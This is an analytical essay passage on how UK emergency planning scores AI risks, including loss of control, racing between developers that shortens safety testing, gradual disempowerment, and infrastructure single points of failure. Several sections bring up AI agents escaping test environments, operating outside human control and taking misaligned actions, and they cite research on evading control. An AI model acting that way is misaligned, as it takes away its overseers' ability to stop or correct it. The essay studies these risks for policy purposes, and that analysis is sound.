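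That position is probably too high, because neither group of experts estimated the likelihood that the register scores. An AI system could operate outside human control for an afternoon and do little damage. The Australian percentage covered any harm that was at least moderate, not only catastrophes. If the 18% in the table is right but only one such event in 50 becomes a catastrophe, the five-year chance of a catastrophe is about 0.4%, and the likelihood score drops from 4 to 2.

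Officials would therefore have to start with a scenario that specifies the kind of AI system involved, what it controls, how long people are unable to stop it and what damage it does in that time. Without those details, nobody can score the scenario's impact or decide which past incidents resemble it. Officials would also need to set a fixed period for any probability. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September on a survey in which dozens of serving and retired US officials put the risk of losing control at 10% or higher. A 10% chance scores 4 if it applies to the next five years, but only 2 if it is spread evenly over a century.

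The lack of past cases is a less convincing reason to leave loss of control off the grid. The register includes a pandemic caused by a disease that nobody has identified yet, and a nuclear miscalculation between foreign powers. However, scientists can learn from earlier pandemics, whereas the closest precedents for loss of control are small incidents from the past year or so.

Records of near misses could help analysts estimate the likelihood of an AI emergency. Suppose companies reported 50 cases a year in which an AI agent got out of its test environment, and one in 1,000 of these led to a national emergency. The chance of an emergency within five years would be about 22%, which scores 4. At one in 10,000, it would be about 2.5%, which scores 3. Even with a count of escapes, analysts would still have to estimate how often one leads to an emergency.

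### A separate register for AI

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a minister at the Cabinet Office, replied five days later without saying yes or no. He said that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk, that the chronic risks analysis also covers it, and that the science department keeps its own AI Risk Register, which does include loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

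So the government had considered the danger, but on a different list. Jarvis gave no scores, so his answer does not show whether officials consider loss of control more or less serious than a pandemic or AI-assisted fraud. The guide published in July does not mention loss of control. That omission does not show that officials think it unlikely, because the public register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. But a hospital or power company reading the guide will find AI described as a tool for attackers and a slow-moving problem, and may plan only for those.

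Another question in February was about how the government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan described research on the problem but did not name any arrangement for coordinating departments.

The government became more specific after the summer's incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), an October 12 press release, names loss of control as a risk to essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It says the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers are also considering how companies could report near misses, and whether to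 strengthen a cybersecurity bill to cover such risks.

Loss of control has thus reached British emergency planning mainly through cybersecurity. This is practical because utilities already have security teams and the government already has a cybersecurity bill it can amend. But a security team may look for an intruder when the problem is an AI agent that the company itself installed and authorized.

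### From AI safety to AI security

AISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The science department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

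Most of the dangers in that announcement have a human adversary, and bias, which usually has none, was dropped. But the institute also works on dangers from AI systems themselves. In his March 2026 answer, Narayan said it was studying which abilities could help an AI system evade human control, and how likely models are to take misaligned actions. It also supports the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people give them.

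The institute's two lines of research resemble the capability and intent ratings that officials use for human attackers. The second has an advantage over intent ratings because researchers can count how often a model breaks its limits without having to infer its intent, as AISI did in its agent tests. These counts can't be used directly as a likelihood in the register, since a model may behave differently in a hospital or power company than in a test, but they are better evidence than officials have for the intentions of many foreign governments.

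In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biological security and chemical weapons, and to examine AI systems from rival countries for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence. The announcement did not list loss of control among the center's priorities, whereas the British institute still researches it.

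## The UK Chronic Risks Analysis and harms that build up without an attacker

In July 2025 the UK government published the Chronic Risks Analysis, a list of 26 slower dangers that is separate from its register of sudden emergencies. The list includes terrorism and fraud, which involve attackers, but many of the risks can do serious harm without one. These include climate change, antibiotic resistance, and three risks that concern technology: the effects of AI, growing reliance on digital platforms, and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

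### AI and technology companies in the analysis

The AI entry covers both deliberate and unintended harm. People may use AI to commit fraud, spread disinformation or attack computers. A system trained on biased data can also treat people unfairly without anyone intending it, and automation could reduce income tax receipts by leaving fewer people in work. Officials add that countries seeking economic and military advantage may enter an AI arms race, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

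The UK Chronic Risks Analysis focuses on attackers when it describes how AI could lead to an emergency. A diagram gives seven examples of risks connected to AI. Only two are sudden emergencies, and both are attacks: a cyberattack, and an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The analysis also suggests an exercise in which organizations combine several chronic risks into a story about their own future. The sample story involves ransomware designed with AI, at a time when companies can't hire enough security staff. A hospital that copied it would prepare for an attack by a criminal gang, but not for the bankruptcy of its AI supplier.

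In 2023, two companies held 70–90% of the UK market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computers and storage over the internet. Officials say this dominance and AI reinforce each other, because the largest companies have the money to develop AI models and owning the leading models makes them more powerful. Officials also imagine a company threatening to leave the country unless the government cuts taxes and regulation. Such a company would be acting deliberately, but a security analyst who listed it as an adversary would give little help to a government that needed advice on competition law.

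### Arrows instead of scores

UK officials decided that estimates of probability and impact work less well for long-lasting risks that affect one another. They reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures, and drew arrows to show which risks make others better or worse. Counting the arrows gives something close to a ranking. Threats from foreign states have the most connections. The dominance of technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. Officials concluded that progress on other problems would do little to reduce this dominance, so it needs its own measures.

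They could not have reached that conclusion from the register's grid, which shows each risk separately. But the count ignores the size of each effect, so a risk with 19 slight effects counts for more than one with three devastating effects. The total also depends on which effects the officials and experts thought of.

This method also prevents officials from comparing chronic risks with attacks. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals has a 10% chance of happening over two years and would cost £500 million, an expected loss of £25 million a year. Suppose also that a dominant software supplier overcharges the same hospitals by £40 million a year. The supplier costs them more, but only the attack appears on the grid, so a minister deciding what to fund may never compare the two. Overcharging is easy to measure in pounds. Officials could give only a rough range for unfair decisions or lost public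 trust, but they already accept very wide ranges for some emergencies.

Departments must explain how chronic risks make emergencies worse, which brings some of these harms into emergency planning. A harm that never causes an emergency is left out of that planning, however large it becomes. In a July progress report on national resilience, the UK Government (2026) recommends using the two documents together. The report mentions AI's risks to jobs, the economy and social trust, but the examples it then gives are cyberattacks and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

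### How the slope became steep

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that looking only for misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before a harm. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

They think influence runs in both directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each country being able to strike back after a surprise attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the other country might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. A war could follow in which neither side used AI to fight.

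Pressure from the situation can also change how people build AI, as when Uber's engineers switched off a car's emergency brake. Legislatures and courts can relieve this pressure within a country through regulation and liability, but relieving it between countries is harder because no higher authority governs them.

A weakness of the argument is that every harm has earlier causes, so an analyst can always go back another step. A structural explanation is most useful when the danger would be about the same with different people involved, and when the explanation identifies something else that someone could change. Competition between AI developers meets both conditions more clearly than the gradual loss of human influence.

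### Competition that shortens safety testing

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to release rival AI models, and each can test its model for three months or one. Their total sales will be worth 100 units. If they release at the same time, each will get 50. Otherwise, the first to release will get 70 and the other 30. Each shortened test adds a 5% chance of an accident that costs society 1,000 units. The company responsible pays 100 of those, so a shortened test costs it 5 units on average. The table shows what each company can expect to earn.

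| | B tests for three months | B tests for one month |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for three months** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 65 |
| **A tests for one month** | A 65, B 30 | A 45, B 45 |

Whatever B does, A earns 15 units more by shortening its tests, and the same is true for B. If both shorten their tests, each earns 45 units instead of the 50 it would earn if neither did, and society's expected losses rise by 100.

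If a security analyst asked A's managers to name the adversary, they would probably name B. But B wants customers and doesn't want to cause an accident. The attack surface would have to be A's testing schedule, which B influences only by being quick. Managers who accepted this description would conclude that they had to beat B, most obviously by releasing sooner, which is the behavior that causes the harm.

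A new law could change the numbers in the table, but replacing A's chief executive would not. If the company responsible had to pay more than 400 of the 1,000 units, a shortened test would cost it more than the 20 units it gains, and both companies would test for three months. A binding minimum testing period would also work. Real companies don't know these numbers, and concern for their reputations may keep some from rushing. But the competitive pressure is real, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for revising its promise to pause development.

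Calling the cause structural can sound like an excuse for the managers. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligence between accident and misuse, because nobody intends the harm but somebody fails to prevent it. Another, Rohin Shah, notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. A company under competitive pressure can still be negligent, so a court could reasonably punish A's managers. The penalty would make other companies more careful only if it outweighed the gain from releasing early.

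### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system plotting to take power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labor and judgment, people lose this leverage, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice become weaker. Competition pushes organizations to hand decisions to AI, because those that refuse fall behind. A loss of control in one area can also cause losses in another, for example when companies made rich by AI use their money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be permanent.

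The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis treats a possible fall in income tax receipts as a problem for the public finances. Kulveit and colleagues also see it as a political problem, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

A hospital might first let AI schedule its operations, then decide which patients see a specialist first, and later draft the budget. Each change saves money, and the board approves them all. Ten years later, the board can still reject the AI's budget, but nobody on the staff knows how to write a replacement.

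An analyst looking for the adversary could suggest the supplier, the AI model or the board, but the supplier wants to sell software, the model follows its instructions, and the board wants to keep the hospital open. The attack surface would include every decision the hospital has delegated, but a check for unauthorized access would find nothing wrong because the hospital delegated them all deliberately. If the analyst named the model as the adversary, the hospital might replace it with a more obedient one and depend on that model just as much.

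The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask who or what a proposal treats as the relevant actor. Its three answers are humans, humans working with AI, and AI systems. "Nobody in particular" would be a more useful answer for this hospital.

People may lose influence well before AI can run institutions alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. It distinguishes the loss of control a person can experience while using an assistant from the more permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Evidence of the first is therefore only weak evidence that the second will follow.

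Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events will unfold this way. He objects that every reaction in such scenarios makes the problem worse, whereas history suggests that people notice large changes and organize against them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they believe is coming.

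He is right that a forecast without opposition is incomplete. But opponents need leverage. For example, a strike by hospital schedulers works only while the hospital needs schedulers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions listen to people, resistance will work best early, when the harm is hardest to see. Nobody has data that could show which effect would be stronger. This scenario is therefore much less certain than the effect of competition on testing, and it is also harder to say what anyone should change.

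### Outages and single points of failure

Security specialists can reply that they already do much of this work, which doesn't require an adversary with a motive. They map which systems depend on one another, plan how to restore services, and look for single points of failure, which are parts whose breakdown would stop everything else.

The 2026 National Risk Register's new entry for "digital resilience failure" is a good example of harm without an attacker. The UK government based it partly on lessons from the global outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Infosecurity Magazine reports that such a failure could shut down emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems, with an impact anywhere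 from moderate to catastrophic.

The software that failed was designed to stop attackers. It had deep access to each computer so it could block hostile programs, and CrowdStrike sent out updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. The deep access and fast updates allowed one mistake to crash millions of machines. An analyst who considered only attacks would have counted the software purely as protection.

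A shared supplier can make each customer safer while making the country less safe. Suppose ten hospitals have separate records systems, each with a 5% chance of failing for a day in any given year. If the failures are independent, the ten systems will almost certainly not all fail on the same day. The hospitals then move to one cloud company, whose system has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The move is sensible for each hospital because it cuts that hospital's own risk by 80%. But there is now a 1% chance each year that all ten will lose their records at once, leaving no unaffected hospital nearby to take their patients.

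Dependency maps can reveal this danger, but governments have been slow to draw them. RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that the UK still thinks of critical infrastructure mainly as utilities and physical sites, and overlooks the few digital companies on which many other sectors rely. For example, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, can take down a significant part of the internet. A flaw in React, a widely used tool for building web pages, can disrupt Cloudflare. *When digital systems fail*, a report from the UN disaster agency UNDRR, urges governments to treat unintended digital failures as a core risk, which suggests that some don't yet do so.

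Recovery plans also assume that there is an earlier state to restore. In the July 2024 outage, technicians knew what state to return the computers to, but the hospital whose staff can no longer write a budget can't restore their skills from a backup. It could have kept them in practice by asking them to draft one budget in five without AI, much as airline pilots practice flying by hand. But it would have had to keep paying for this practice without an outage to show that the money was well spent.

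### Normal accidents and analysis that starts from the loss

Perrow's normal accident theory suggests that some failures in complex, closely linked systems will happen even where the maps are good. A university has many unexpected interactions, but one canceled lecture rarely stops the rest. In a nuclear power plant, faults can combine unexpectedly and spread quickly, so Perrow considered occasional serious accidents there "normal", however careful the staff. Extra safety devices can add to the danger by creating more interactions. Critics reply that some organizations, such as aircraft carrier crews, have run dangerous systems for years with few serious accidents. The theory is therefore better at showing where to expect surprises than at predicting how often they will occur.

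In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids "threat modeling" as a general term because it implies a threat actor, which some AI risks don't have. For risks that arise from many interacting causes, Chin suggests techniques such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for complex systems such as aircraft and spacecraft. Analysts begin with the loss they want to prevent and leave open who or what might cause it. The method has four steps:

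1. List the losses, and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives.
3. Ask how each control action, or the lack of it, could create a hazard.
4. Work out why a controller might act that way.

For company A, the loss could be serious injury to people who follow the model's advice. The hazard is that the public is using a model with a dangerous fault the company has not fixed. A release manager controls the model, the board controls the manager, and a regulator may control the company. In the third step, analysts consider four ways a control action can go wrong.

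| How the action goes wrong | Example at company A |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Testers find a dangerous fault, but the manager doesn't halt the release |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The manager approves the release before the tests are finished |
| Someone takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager orders a halt after thousands of people have used the model |
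| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The company stops monitoring after a week, before a rare fault appears |

The fourth step of the analysis considers competition. The manager might approve an unfinished test because the board hears about B's launch plans every week but sees test results only once a quarter. The manager might also approve it because an intruder altered the results, so STPA can cover attacks without starting from them. The company could give the board weekly test results and let the testers block a release. These changes would not remove the pressure from B, so analysts would also have to ask what information and powers the regulator lacks.

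STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether shortened testing is a greater danger than ransomware. It is also harder to apply to the gradual loss of human influence, because analysts would have to agree on how much influence is too little, and the people at the top of their control diagram would be losing that influence.

### Whether security thinking encourages secrecy and racing

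Some critics think treating AI as a security matter can cause the kind of harm that security analysts overlook. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized the overuse of threat modeling in 2023, and Sarah Myers West make a version of this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They write that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify accepting more danger. In their view, vague new tests are replacing the established engineering standards for nuclear and defense systems. They argue that militaries are therefore adopting less safe and less secure AI faster, which harms the national security it is supposed to protect.

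Secrecy can add to the problem. Officials have good reason to classify a list of weaknesses that would help an enemy, but then outside engineers can't check whether the list is accurate or whether it leaves out failures that involve no enemy.

Countries face much the same pressure to race as companies A and B. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought his country would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If officials in two countries hold this view and each side believes the other has started, both will build the weapons. Cyber operations create a similar problem, because a country that expects an attack may break into its rival's networks first, and the rival will see this as preparation for an attack.

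Security specialists can answer that the adversaries exist whatever anyone calls the problem. Ransomware gangs were locking hospital files before governments began to describe AI as a security matter, and they would continue if governments stopped describing it that way. Khlaaf and Myers West don't deny this, and they want military AI to meet stricter standards, partly because unreliable systems give real adversaries more weaknesses to exploit.

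The reply justifies defending against adversaries, but it doesn't show that every measure taken in the name of defense is wise. One way to judge a measure is to ask what would happen if a rival copied it. Two countries that fix the flaws in their hospitals' software both become safer, but if both shorten their tests to deploy AI first, both face more accidents and neither gains a lead.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that even adversaries can agree to limit a technology when they recognize a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each side checked the other's compliance largely by satellite, so the treaty depended on intelligence analysts whose job was to watch an adversary.
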